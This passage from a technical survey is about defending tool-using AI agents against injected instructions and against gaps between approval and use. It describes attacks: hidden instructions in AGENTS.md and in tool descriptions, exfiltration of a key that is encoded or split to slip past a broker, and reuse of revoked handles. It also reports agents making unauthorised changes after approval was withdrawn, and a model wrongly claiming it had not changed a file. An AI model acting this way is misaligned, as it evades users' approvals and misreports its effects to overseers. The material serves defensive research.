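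*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) includes the arguments in the permission. A model is given only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and it determines which tools the task needs and where each important argument may come from. For instance, a payee might have to match the user's request exactly or come from a particular field of a bill that the user named. Before each call, fixed code checks that the actual values follow these rules and that the agent has not used up the permitted number of calls.

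This can catch some designation errors, because ToolFence records part of what the user meant. If the user asked to pay BillPay and the model writes another payee, the values don't match. But the tool receives the value itself. If that value is a name, the payment service still has to resolve it.

| System | What the model writes | What the tool receives | Can a name be resolved again after the check? |
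|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw | A reference ID | The stored data | Not for the stored data |
| LACUNA | A variable | The capability and any other arguments | Not for the capability, but a path passed with it can be |
| CapScope | A path or command | The same path or command | Yes |
| AgentCap | Tool arguments | The same arguments, after a token check | Yes, if they are names |
| ToolFence | Tool arguments | The same arguments, after a comparison | Yes, if they are names |

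### How well permission checks stop injected instructions

CapScope, AgentCap and ToolFence all greatly reduced the success of injected instructions in their developers' tests:

| System | Test | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | 75 code repairs per condition, Qwen3.5 Flash | 47 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 68 repairs completed, compared with 72 |
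| AgentCap | 949 AgentDojo attacks, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points lower |
| AgentCap | 949 AgentDojo attacks, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points lower |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 2.0 points lower |

These figures don't show which system is best, since the models and attacks differ. They also provide little evidence about check-then-use gaps, because none of the reported attacks changed what an approved name referred to.

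The CapScope experiment shows why giving each agent separate permissions helps. Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects and placed hostile instructions in five kinds of text, such as a source comment or test output. They ran each combination three times under each of four sets of rules, for 300 runs in total. A general list of forbidden actions barely helped, and attacks still succeeded in 46 of 75 runs. Permissions tailored to the task but shared by all the agents reduced this to 33. Separate permissions reduced it to three, although the model attempted the injected action in 34 runs.

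In all three successful attacks, the instructions were in AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent's permissions are too broad, or if injected text influences which permissions the main agent requests for it. Runs with CapScope also took longer, averaging 316 seconds compared with 145 without restrictions, partly because the model kept retrying refused actions.

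AgentCap's results depend on policies that people wrote for each benchmark before the tests. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, it reduced the attack success rate from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once. Some of the remaining attacks used arguments that the policy didn't restrict, and others targeted only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't protect.

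Li and colleagues tested how much ToolFence's argument checks contributed. On a benchmark of injected text and poisoned memory with Llama 3.3 70B, 45.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 24.0% with ToolFence but no argument checks, and 5.1% with the full system. Restricting which tools an agent may use is therefore much less effective than also restricting what it may use them on.

The argument checks can fail when the request itself contains the wrong value. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so ToolFence accepted it. ToolFence also failed to stop some attacks spread over many steps, in which planted records gradually make a harmful action look like part of the task. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded, down from 76.3% without a defence.

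### Opaque and descriptive labels

A label such as f-8c1 doesn't show what it refers to. The model has to rely on the part of the conversation where the label was introduced, and in a long conversation the harness may have shortened or removed that part. A label alone is also not enough for a task that depends on a document's content. Ma and Schmid included summaries in all their benchmark tests because many of the tasks require the model to read text.

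Opaque labels seem to do less harm when the model only has to pass a value along. In one test, Ma and Schmid also replaced up to 20% of the harmless fields with reference IDs, and the agent still completed about 82% of tasks. In another, they stopped replacing IDs with the real values in later tool calls, and the number of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 55 to 45 out of 97. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which requires exact text. The test shows that the harness has to make the substitution reliably, but not whether a model would do better with more readable labels.

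Descriptive labels help the model choose the right handle, but they can also mislead it. If the harness builds labels from file names or email subjects, anyone who can name a file or send an email can influence which handle the model picks. For example, someone could rename the salary file quarterly-report-final.csv. Tool descriptions have a similar weakness. On MCPTox, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in these descriptions, 38.1% of attacks on an undefended agent with Qwen3-max succeeded. ToolFence reduced this to 6.1%. It lets the agent read the descriptions but doesn't use them to decide what the agent may do.

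A harness can combine the two approaches by pairing a meaningless label with a description. The description should come from facts the broker has checked, such as the file's type, the folder where the broker found it and the step of the task that needed it. If the description includes a file name or an email subject, the harness should mark that text as untrusted. The harness should also update the description when the object changes, or the model may choose a file for content it no longer has.

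Like the model, the user who approves an action cannot tell what "attach f-2e9" means. The harness should look up the label before it asks for approval, so that the user sees salaries.csv and Alice's address.

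## Revoking handles and rechecking authority before an effect

A harness can delete a label from its handle table so that the model can no longer use it. But that doesn't revoke a descriptor that a tool already holds or a token that the broker has already issued. The drawback of resolving a name early is that the handle keeps working after the reason for granting it is gone.

### A descriptor that survives a permission change

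The kernel checks a local file's permissions when a program opens the file, but not at each later read. Suppose the user changes their mind about report.txt:

1. At 10:00 the broker opens report.txt, the user approves it, and the tool receives a read-only descriptor.
2. At 10:05 the user notices customers' names in the report and removes everyone's permission to read the file.
3. At 10:10 the tool reads through its descriptor and gets the full text.
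4. A minute later another program under the same account tries to open report.txt by name, and the kernel refuses.

Looking the name up again would have given the result the user wanted. The new permissions have no effect on the descriptor for the same reason that re-pointing the name has none.

The broker can close its own descriptor, but the tool has a separate descriptor for the same open file. Ending the tool closes that descriptor, but not any copy the tool has passed to another process. Capsicum has the same limitation, since a broker can narrow a descriptor's rights only before passing it on. Some network file systems behave differently because the server checks permissions on every request.

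### Expiry, single use, forwarders and epochs

If a token expires after ten minutes and the user withdraws approval after two, the token still works for another eight. A shorter lifetime reduces this gap but interrupts slow tasks. A single-use token limits the agent to one use, but that use can still come after the user has withdrawn approval.

To end access at once, the broker can put a revocable forwarder in front of the object. The broker keeps the descriptor, and the tool sends its read requests to the forwarder over a socket:

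```python
class Forwarder:
    def __init__(self, fd):
        self.fd, self.lock = fd, threading.Lock()

    def read(self, size, offset):
        with self.lock:
            if self.fd is None:
                raise Refused("revoked")
            return os.pread(self.fd, size, offset)

    def revoke(self):
        with self.lock:
            if self.fd is not None:
                os.close(self.fd)
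                self.fd = None
```

The lock makes the check and the read a single step. Without it, another thread could close the descriptor after the check, and the read could reach a different file that reused the same number.

A forwarder delays every read, and programs that expect an ordinary file need changes to work with a forwarder. It also can't take back text that the tool has already received.

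Epoch numbers let a broker revoke many handles together. The broker keeps a current epoch E for a group of handles, such as all those for one task, and stores the epoch at the time of issue, e(h), with each handle h. It accepts a handle only if

e(h) = E

Adding one to E invalidates every earlier handle in the group without the broker having to find them. But whoever checks a handle needs the current value of E, so a remote service that refreshes its copy once a minute may accept a revoked handle for up to a minute.

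Forwarders and epochs both depend on every use passing through a trusted component. A tool that holds a bare descriptor calls the kernel directly, and the kernel has no record of the broker's approvals.

### PORTICO's timeout repair

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor between a coding agent's model and its tools. For each task, a developer writes a contract that lists the files available at the start, the files the model may request later, the events that end access granted on request, and anything forbidden throughout.

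In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to src/api.py and carry it through to src/serialization.py. The task goes as follows:

1. **Start.** The model can use src/api.py and its test file, and can run the tests. It tries to read notes/packaging.md, which the contract forbids, and the monitor refuses.
2. **Request.** The model asks for access to src/serialization.py.
3. **Grant.** The contract lists this file as available on request, so the monitor issues one handle for reading it and one for writing it. Nothing has read the file yet.
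4. **Use.** The model reads and edits the file through these handles.
5. **Closure.** The tests pass. The monitor closes the grant and removes both handles from the tools it offers the model.
6. **Refused replay.** The model submits one of the old handles. The monitor finds that the grant has closed and refuses before anything touches the file.

The monitor keeps a table of handles, each tied to one task, epoch, file and kind of operation. Every use of a handle passes through the monitor, so the monitor works much like a forwarder.

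A grant closes only after a trusted event, such as a test run that the monitor started or a decision by an authenticated user. If the model writes that it has finished, the grant stays open. Reopening a closed grant also takes a new trusted event, so the model can't get the handles back just by asking.

A PORTICO handle is tied less firmly to one object than a file descriptor is. In the published examples, a handle stands for a path, so a file tool that opened the path at each use would resolve the name again. A developer could avoid this by storing an open descriptor in the monitor's record. The system would then keep using the same object and could still revoke access to it.

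### What closing a grant prevented, and what it cost

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. In ten runs, both versions completed the task and stayed within the contract. The agent then tried to read a file again after its grant should have ended. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the other version permitted all ten.

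A separate audit used fixed sequences of calls that wrote to a file once under a live grant and tried to write again after closure. PORTICO carried out none of the six forbidden writes, and the version without revocation carried out all six. The result was the same in six cases where a language model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, was told to reuse the old handle. Those cases included file writes, network requests and changes to git data.

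These results confirm that the mechanism works, but the outcome was nearly certain because the comparison removed only revocation. They don't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

Closing grants also stopped some legitimate work. Across 42 combinations of a model and a real software project, agents completed 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no trusted way to reopen it, and some models didn't request a new one.

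It is less clear whether hiding expired options from the model helps. In one set of tests, the model made 67 forbidden requests with PORTICO's narrow list of options and 84 with a broad list. In a smaller set of tests, it made 48 with the narrow list and 39 with the broad one. The monitor blocked all of these requests, so the protection came from its check at the time of use.

PORTICO's guarantee assumes complete mediation, which means that every effect, including those of shell commands, passes through the monitor. It also assumes that the monitor handles one request at a time. In a harness that runs calls in parallel, a write could pass the check and still go ahead after the grant has closed. Such a harness has to put closures and effects into a single order, as the forwarder's lock does, or check the handle again immediately before the effect.

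### When another system withdraws the approval

PORTICO responds to the events that its contract lists, but an approval may also depend on facts stored in other systems. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* gives an example in which an agent prepares a software release and an approval service then withdraws the only approval for it. The program and the target server haven't changed, so a version condition such as If-Match still passes and the release goes out. The paper proposes re-evaluating authority at the moment of the effect.

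One of its experiments used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with three commercial models. In 12 runs, the approval to publish to production disappeared without notice after the agent had read it. A release service that checked only the repository's state published all 12 changes, while one that checked the approval in the same transaction as the publication published none. In 11 of the 12 runs with the second service, the agent then published to a test environment, which had its own approval and was the fallback named in the instructions.

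The agents did not reliably notice such changes themselves. In another test, the system prompt told them to act only while their approval still held. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 of 36 runs ended in an unauthorised change when the agent received no notice that its approval had been withdrawn, compared with one run when it did. With Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 34 without a notice and ten with one.

Even a check at the right moment can go wrong if it tests each fact separately. Suppose a user gave approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moved to version 8, and the user gave approval 4 for that version but later revoked it. If a checker tests separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches the current version, approval 3 passes the first test and approval 4 passes the second, although no live approval covers version 8. The paper's monitor, CommitGate,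 therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition.

If different services hold the approval and the resource, no single transaction covers both. CommitGate's answer is a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact effect, which the approval service issues and the resource service uses up in the same transaction as the write. The reservation can outlive a revocation until it expires. If it lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the write happens at most

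τ + 2ε

after the approval service issued the reservation. With a five-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, that is 5.2 seconds. To revoke access any faster, the services would have to coordinate each write or provide a way to cancel reservations.

### BSC-R's witness for the action and its authority

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* presents a mechanism called BSC-R, which combines an exact record of the approved action with a fresh look at the authority behind it. When the system approves an action, it issues a witness:

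τ = MAC_k(canon(a) ‖ canon(π(z_q)) ‖ n)

Here τ is the witness, not a duration. MAC_k works like the HMAC in a macaroon, with a secret key k. The action is a, and z_q is the system's state at approval. The function π selects the parts of that state that matter for authority, such as who is acting, what they may do and which policy applies. As before, canon puts data into a standard form. The symbol ‖ joins the pieces, and n is a number used only once.

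Just before the effect, the trusted component that performs it recomputes the code from the action it is about to take and the current state z_c. If the action or any selected fact has changed, the codes differ and the component does not perform the effect. It also checks directly for revocation and confirms that n is unused. If all the checks pass, it marks n as used and performs the effect in one atomic step.

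The main test used 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo runs. A program changed the action, the authority or other relevant facts after approval, which left 4,403 calls invalid and 5,899 valid:

| What the system checked | Invalid calls that went through |
|---|---|
| Everything, but only at approval | 100% |
| The action alone, at the effect | 60.5% |
| State and authority alone, at the effect | 39.0% |
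| The action, state and authority, at the effect | 0 of 4,403 |

All four versions let every valid call through, so BSC-R didn't reach zero by refusing more work. The 60.5% is the most relevant figure for stored requests, because it shows how much can go wrong when a system preserves the request exactly but ignores changes in authority. But the proportions depend on the mix of changes that the program generated and don't predict how often real approvals become outdated. The author discarded an earlier version of this experiment because its validation was circular.

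### Why BSC-R ignores the authorisation's identifier

An earlier version of BSC-R required the authorisation to have the same identifier at approval and at the effect. However, the software that produced authorisations could regenerate one under a new identifier without changing who could do what. BSC-R treated the new identifier as a change in authority and refused valid actions. The current version compares what the authorisation permits instead of its identifier, and still requires the action itself to match exactly.

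This kind of comparison can fail if π omits a relevant fact, because one authorisation can then be substituted for another that permits something different.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tested BSC-R more widely, using 2,560 attacks on systems that pass an agent's request through several components. BSC-R stopped all 1,200 non-replay attacks that changed a fact on its short list, and it also handled replays correctly. Across all 2,560 attacks, 25% still produced an invalid effect. Most of these involved facts that BSC-R doesn't track, such as where a value came from or whether a component had altered the request correctly.

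Zheng and Yang give an example of a familiar problem with names. A policy check approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a later component translates that name into a bank account. If a compromised component supplies the attacker's account and the system issues its permit after this step, the permit matches the attacker's payment. CONTINUITY, the system they propose, requires a signed statement from a trusted directory that the account belongs to merchant 9. Just before the effect, it also rechecks the caller, the exact action, the policy and whether anyone has revoked the grant.

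CONTINUITY allowed none of the 2,560 attacks, but its developers, who run a security company, also wrote the suite. They used no language model and simulated all the effects. The test of BSC-R wasn't entirely blind either, since an earlier run on this suite had prompted the change to how BSC-R compares authorisations.

### Which facts to fix early and which to check late

For some facts, the user wants the action to use the value they saw. If they approved a file, the action should use that file even if its name later refers to a different one. For other facts, the user wants the action to use the current value. The clearest example is whether they have withdrawn the approval.

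In the notation used earlier, let o be the approved object and let Auth(a, s) be true if action a has authority in state s. The action should run only if

Bind(a, s_u) = o and Auth(a, s_u)

A handle can guarantee the first condition in advance but not the second, because s_u doesn't exist yet when the broker issues the handle.

| Fact | When to settle it | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Which file or account | At approval | Descriptor or permanent identifier |
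| Approved content and arguments | At approval | Sealed copy or stored request |
| The most the tool may do | At approval | Narrow rights or a narrow token |
| Whether the approval still stands | At the effect | Forwarder, epoch or approval record |
| Current policy and the caller's role | At the effect | Fresh check by the component that acts |
| Facts such as an unpaid invoice | At the effect | Condition in the service's transaction |
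| Whether any uses remain | At the effect | Durable record that changes with the effect |

The late checks have to be atomic with the effect, like the bank's version check. The kernel doesn't check the broker's approval records during a file write, so the broker has to ensure atomicity itself. The broker could let the tool write to a temporary copy, then take a lock that also covers revocation and, while holding it, check the approval and move the copy into place.

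Reading is harder to control this way because a tool can keep any text it has received. The broker has to check before each disclosure, and it should send a sensitive file in small pieces if the user might withdraw access partway through.

### Crashes and retries with single-use grants

If the broker crashes after using its single-use token, it can't determine whether Alice's payment went through. The same problem occurs when the bank's reply is lost.

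Li and colleagues specify a protocol for this problem in PACE, their system for checking tool calls:

1. The system writes the complete proposed call to a durable log. If the call passes the checks, it issues a token that covers this attempt, the logged call, a version number for the recorded state and a policy epoch.
2. The executor, the component that makes the call, checks that both numbers are still current. It then spends the token with a compare-and-swap, an atomic operation that changes "unused" to "used" only if the token is still unused.
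3. The executor writes a DISPATCH record to the log before it sends anything.
4. It sends the call and logs the outcome.

After a crash, the system uses the log to choose a safe recovery. If there is no DISPATCH record, the executor sent nothing and the system can cancel the attempt. If there is a DISPATCH record but no outcome, the system marks the result as UNKNOWN. It must then reread the affected resource before any later step relies on it. Any further attempt gets a new identifier but also keeps one that links it to the original operation.

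The protocol ensures that nobody can use a token twice. As with stored requests, making exactly one payment still requires the bank's support. Li and colleagues have only specified this protocol, and the prototype they tested checks whether a decision is still current within a single process, without a durable log or single-use tokens.

An agent can also pay twice without reusing a token. If it gets no reply, it may ask again, and the broker may issue a new token under the same approval. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran three families of models through 10,152 trials in which the outcome of an action was uncertain, and the agents repeated an equivalent call in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58% when a confirmation got lost and 46% after a timeout. Since every trial included an uncertain outcome, these rates would be much lower in ordinary work.

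Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the user's decision instead of uses of a token. It keeps one durable record for each combination of action and confirmation, along with a budget b, the number of times the agent may act. A repeated request returns the existing record. Each permitted use then moves through three states:

ISSUED → PREPARED → COMMITTED

The step to PREPARED is atomic and creates an idempotency key that stays the same through every retry. If the service recognises the key, the numbers of effects, admitted uses and issued uses satisfy

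N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b

This design needs a stable identifier for the user's confirmation, whereas BSC-R had to ignore the authorisation's identifier. These requirements are compatible because a regenerated authorisation may permit exactly the same action but mustn't let the agent reuse an approval it has already used up.

The same record determines what happens when a revocation and a retry coincide. If the revocation arrives while the use is still ISSUED, the action can't start. Once the use is PREPARED, the request may already have reached the bank, so recovery continues with the same key. A user who cancels at that point can't assume the payment has stopped.

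Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process in 12,000 tests and found duplicate effects only when the service did not recognise the key. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records did just as well as CapLease, so the protection comes from the durable record and not from the form of the token.

Durable records add some delay. Issuing and verifying with BSC-R took a median of 0.087 milliseconds in one test. A later test that also used its permanent record of spent numbers took 21 milliseconds.

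If a service offers no idempotency keys, the broker should check the account's history for the payment before retrying. A payment that is still processing may not appear there yet, so if the history is inconclusive, the broker should let the user decide whether to retry.

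## Testing whether the approved object is the one used

A developer who has replaced a name with a handle needs to check that the change worked. For a race, running the attack many times to see whether it ever succeeds can easily give the wrong answer, because a mistimed attack looks the same as one that the fix stopped.

### Why a lost race looks like a fix

Suppose an attack on a flawed program succeeds in a fraction q of runs. The program then survives n runs with probability

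(1 − q)ⁿ

Naeem and Henry measured q for the runc flaw described earlier, in which `mount` looked up a checked path a second time. The attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs, or about 30%. At that rate, a tester who does ten runs has about a 3% chance of missing the flaw. A similar attack on an old version of crun succeeded in only 2 of 2,000 runs in one set of tests. At that rate, a tester would need about 3,000 runs to reduce the chance of missing the flaw to 5%.

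The tester also doesn't know q in advance. On identical virtual machines, crun's rate varied between 0.1% and 1.6%, and an attack using 19 containers at once raised it to as much as 29%.

In runc, the median gap between the last check and the use was at most 28 microseconds. The 1.7 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured between two tool calls is about 60,000 times as long, so both attackers and testers can easily act within that gap. The gap between a broker's own check and use is probably closer to runc's, and a tester who relies on lucky timing could miss a flaw there.

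Refusals can mislead a tester too. In the unsuccessful runs against runc, the attack lost the race 712 times, and runc refused the altered path 685 times. All of these runs used the flawed version, so an error message alone is not evidence of a fix. When testing Claude Code's approvals, Wang at first counted an attack as failed if the harness had refused any tool call during the run, even if a different call had already succeeded. Correcting this mistake raised one result from 16 successful attacks in 20 runs to all 20.

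### How Chronos forces the race

Naeem and Henry's testing tool, Chronos, stops the program at the critical moment so that the attack cannot come too late. The tester writes a short specification that names the program, the call to stop, the attacker's change and, where needed, a rule for judging the result. A test of the runc flaw then has five steps:

1. **Hold.** Chronos starts runc and waits for the `mount` call. It uses the seccomp notifications described earlier, so the kernel suspends the call before it resolves the path.
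2. **Record.** Chronos notes which directory the path leads to at that point.
3. **Change.** A helper process swaps this directory for a link to a canary, which is a marked directory that exists only for the test. The helper has only the permissions that a real attacker would have.
4. **Release.** When the swap is complete, Chronos lets the kernel carry out runc's call.
5. **Observe.** Chronos checks which of the two directories the mount covered.

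A defence shouldn't let the call continue like this, but a tester wants to observe the kernel's second lookup. In the notation used earlier, Chronos makes sure the state changes between the check and the use, then observes Bind(a, s_u) directly.

Chronos labels a version vulnerable if the call acted on the canary. It labels a version fixed only if it has positive evidence, for example that the call acted on the original directory even though the swap had finished. A refusal counts as positive evidence only if the program stops before the call and gives the fix's own error message. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the result is indeterminate.

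With the call held, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs of the vulnerable version of runc. In all 50 runs of the fixed version, the mount reached the original directory.

Adding a fixed delay to the program is a less reliable way to widen the gap. The swap took a median of 0.7 milliseconds. No attack succeeded in 200 runs with delays of up to 0.1 milliseconds, but all 200 succeeded with delays of 1 millisecond or more. A delay long enough on one computer may be too short on another, which would make the flawed program appear fixed.

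Chronos also reduces the number of test runs needed to find which code change fixed a flaw. For the runc flaw, a tester had 19 changes to choose from, and identifying one of 19 takes about 4.2 bits of information. At a success rate of 20%, an ordinary run provides at most 0.116 bits. Naeem and Henry calculate that any search using such runs needs more than 32 of them on average to be right 95% of the time, while Chronos needed six. The tests are fast enough to run on every code change, with a median of less than half a second each on GitHub's standard test machines.

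Chronos tests only the race in its specification, so it can miss the same flaw in a different call. It also can't force every race. For example, if the program and the attacker's change need the same lock, stopping the program also blocks the change.

### Fixes that missed a path

Naeem and Henry used Chronos to check whether published fixes worked. All 22 fixes they tested against the original attack stopped it. They also moved the attack to other places where a fixed program still resolved a name, and 12 of 14 fixes stopped these variants.

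One of the two failures was in rpm, a program that installs software packages. Version 4.18.0 used descriptors to prevent an attacker from redirecting a permission change to another file. But when an upgrade left a file's content unchanged, rpm still changed the permissions by name. Under Chronos, this version changed the canary's permissions just as the unfixed version did. Version 4.18.1 used the descriptor in that case too and did not change the canary's permissions. Debian 12's package contained the incomplete fix, although Debian's security tracker listed it as fixed. Debian has since corrected the entry.

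The other failure was in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate. The notes for version 4.8 described a mitigation for an unsafe permission change, but versions 4.8 and 4.9 each failed all ten held runs. Without the hold, the attack succeeded once in 1,200 runs, so an ordinary test would almost certainly have missed it. Some systems confine chrony in a way that can block the attack.

Introducing a handle can also break an older protection. When runc's developers fixed the `mount` race by switching to a descriptor, the same change undid an earlier fix for a different attack. The advisories did not list the affected versions until 21 months later. Developers should therefore keep the tests for old flaws and run them after every such change.

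### Zero-Trust Agent Cells: a test of the whole approach

Chronos tests one call at a time. Commey tested a complete system for coding agents, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), which includes the broker described in earlier sections. The agent runs in a cell, a kernel sandbox that lets it do little more than load its own software and connect to the broker. It can't open the project's files directly. Commey assumes an attacker already controls everything in the cell, including the model.

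The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. **Authenticate.** It checks the cell's signature, refuses repeated requests, and confirms that the cell may use the requested tool.
2. **Resolve.** It works out which file, program or server the request refers to. For a file, it records the resolved path and the inode number.
3. **Decide.** It applies the policy to what it found and allows the request, denies it or requires approval.
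4. **Gate.** If the request needs approval, the broker holds it and shows the reviewer the resolved operation.
5. **Execute.** It carries out the resolved operation and checks that it has reached the object it authorised.
6. **Record.** It writes a signed log entry before the effect and another afterwards. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later alterations are detectable.

Each approval works once, expires after ten minutes, and covers only one cell, one tool, the reviewed arguments and the resolved object. For a new file, the approval records that the file doesn't exist yet. After the reviewer agrees, the agent resends the request, and the broker resolves everything again and compares the result with the approval.

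ZTAC doesn't keep a descriptor open while it waits for the reviewer, and its inode number comparison doesn't detect in-place edits.

The broker applies the same path rules to programs it starts. It translates the rules into a sandbox for each program, so a Python script can't read a file that the agent would need approval to read.

### The 74 attacks

Commey wrote 74 scripted attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. Each attack has its own check, which tests what actually happened instead of relying on the broker's reply. For example, a check may look for a secret canary string in a server's log or a new commit in the project's history. Commey counted tests that didn't run properly as invalid, not as successful defences.

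| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Held for review | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| List of permitted tools and commands | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| The same list with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 |

The third configuration imitates the protection that deployed coding agents use. It stopped many attacks that tried to write outside the project or open a network connection, but it failed against all eight attacks that planted a file for a program outside the sandbox to run later. It also let six of the ten disclosed incidents succeed. ZTAC blocked seven of the ten and held the other three for review.

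The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of ZTAC. Six attacks target approvals, for example by using one approval twice. These were bound to succeed against configurations that never ask for approval. Without them, 50 of 68 attacks succeeded against the command sandbox and two against ZTAC, which is still a large difference.

In both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC, the agent sent a secret key to a server it was allowed to contact. One attack encoded the key and the other split it between two requests, so the broker didn't recognise it when searching for secrets. Resolving the name correctly doesn't prevent these attacks, because the data went to the approved server.

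Whether the 14 attacks held for review succeed depends on a person's judgement. ZTAC helps by showing the resolved operation, so a request to read config.txt appears as "read .env" if that name resolves to .env. But Commey didn't test human reviewers, and someone who approved requests without reading them would let most of these attacks through.

### Lost work and added delay

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, and a simulated reviewer had to approve eight requests. The three operations that failed were starting another program from Python, creating a Python virtual environment (a separate set of tools for one project), and reading a protected settings file from Python. The simpler configurations completed all 46.

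ZTAC did worse on longer tasks, completing four of seven workflows, such as editing a feature, testing it and committing it. The other three needed a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs, or the command `git commit -a`. ZTAC refuses `git commit -a` because the command commits whatever edits the project's files contain when it runs, which may differ from what the reviewer saw. An agent can avoid this last problem by preparing specific changes before it asks for approval.

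A request that does nothing takes about 4 milliseconds, mostly to write a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request after a restart. ZTAC adds 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to starting a program. The broker handles one request at a time, so a slow program blocks every other cell that uses it, which is a bigger limitation than these delays.

### What object binding contributed

Commey also removed individual defences to see which attacks would then succeed:

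| Defence removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The approval requirement | 18 |
| The cell around the agent | 10 |
| Path rules in the sandbox for started programs | 7 |
| Applying file rules to the resolved file instead of the requested name | 5 |
| Tying approvals to the resolved object and git's state | 2 |
| The component-by-component path walk | 0 |
| The ban on starting other processes | 0 |
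| Both the path walk and the ban | 1 |

The approval requirement matters most in this suite because, without it, the agent can read the password file or make a commit. Tying approvals to objects only prevents the agent from using an approval for one object on a different one.

The figure of two understates the value of resolving names, because ZTAC resolves them in several places. Applying file rules to the requested name lets five attacks through, including one of those two, so six different attacks succeeded across the two tests. All these counts depend on how many attacks of each kind Commey wrote, so they don't show which defences matter most in real use.

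The last three rows involve a race in which a background process swaps a folder while the broker reads a file. Commey repeated this attack ten times for each combination of defences. It succeeded every time with both defences removed and never with at least one in place. The ten successes without the defences show that the attack reliably reached the gap, which makes zero successes in ten runs stronger evidence than it would normally be.

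### Seven gaps in ZTAC itself

While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing attacks had missed. Seven were gaps between names and objects. The first two are the approval flaws described earlier.

| What ZTAC had checked | What it left unbound | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The request's arguments | The file that the approved name led to | Tie the approval to the resolved file |
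| The commit command | The changes prepared for the commit | Tie the approval to git's recorded state |
| A resolved path | The folders on that path when the file was opened | Open each folder in turn and refuse links |
| Files inside a protected folder | The folder's own name, which a script could give to another folder | Protect the folder's name as well |
| The spelling of a new file's name | The file that another tool would open under a different spelling | Ignore letter case in the rules |
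| A file name, as plain text | How the sandbox would read that text within its own rules | Escape every name before adding it to the rules |
| One name of a file | The file's other names, which the sandbox treated separately | Start no program while the project contains files with several hard links |

The eighth flaw was an ordinary bug. A setting meant to stop git from running other programs also broke its normal display of changes. The tests of ordinary work missed this because they used only the summary version of that display.

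Commey notes that all seven gaps were in checks that the design treated as internal. Developers should therefore also look for names inside the broker, wherever one component passes a string to another.

Commey designed, built and attacked ZTAC alone, so the results need independent confirmation. The test suite includes tests for flaws that Commey had already fixed, and Commey kept finding new ways to give a file another name while extending it. ZTAC is a macOS prototype that relies on a sandbox interface Apple has deprecated. The tests used one small Python project and scripted requests instead of a working agent. However, Commey has published the code and the attacks, so other researchers can repeat the tests on a Mac.

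### An acceptance checklist

Commey's approval tests also show a simple way to time the change. The approval prompt already pauses the action, so the tester can make the change while the request is waiting and then approve it. For a gap inside the broker, the tester needs a tool like Chronos or a test version of the broker that waits until the change has finished.

Each test needs three runs. In the first, nothing changes and the action should succeed. In the second, the tester makes the change against a version without the protection, and the attack should succeed. If it doesn't, the test isn't exercising the check-then-use gap. In the third, the tester makes the same change against the real system.

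The tester should judge the result by inspecting the file, server or account, because the agent's report can be wrong. In one of Wang's tests, the user had approved `cat`, a command that displays files, but the shell found a planted program with the same name. That program changed another file in all 20 runs. In one run, the model wrote that it would not make such a change, although the program had already made it.

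| Action | Change between approval and use | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Re-point the file's name, or a folder on its path, at a canary | The tool gets the approved file or a refusal, and the canary's text appears nowhere |
| Read a file through a sandboxed tool | Rename a canary to the approved file's name | The tool reads the approved file or nothing |
| Run a script | Replace the script by renaming another file; in a second test, edit it in place | The approved text runs, or nothing runs |
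| Run a program by name | Put another program with that name earlier on the search path | The other program never runs |
| Create a file | Put a link to a canary under the new name | The broker refuses, and the canary is unchanged |
| Overwrite a file | Save a newer version under the same name | The newer version survives |
| Commit to git | Prepare an extra change; in a second test, add a hook that does so | The commit contains only the reviewed changes, or git makes no commit |
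| Stop a process | Let the process end first | The broker reports that it has ended, and no other process stops |
| Send a stored request | Retry with a different argument | The service's records show no sign of the altered request |
| Send a single-use request | Send two retries at once; in a second test, lose the service's reply and retry | The service's records show at most one effect |
| Act on a remote record | Change a fact that the approval relied on | The service refuses, and its records show no effect |
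| Contact a server | Make the host name or a redirect lead to a canary server | The canary server receives no request |
| Use a label from the handle table | Close that handle and open a different file | The harness refuses the old label |
| Use any approval | Withdraw it before the effect starts | No effect follows |

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway returns status 409 with the message "effect_mismatch" for the altered stored request. The tester should still check the service's records, because the status shows only what the gateway reported.

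ZTAC would not pass every row. It matches servers by host name, and Commey acknowledges that ZTAC would contact an internal address if a permitted name resolved to it. A developer who can't make a row pass should remove that action or tell the reviewer which part of what they approve can still change.
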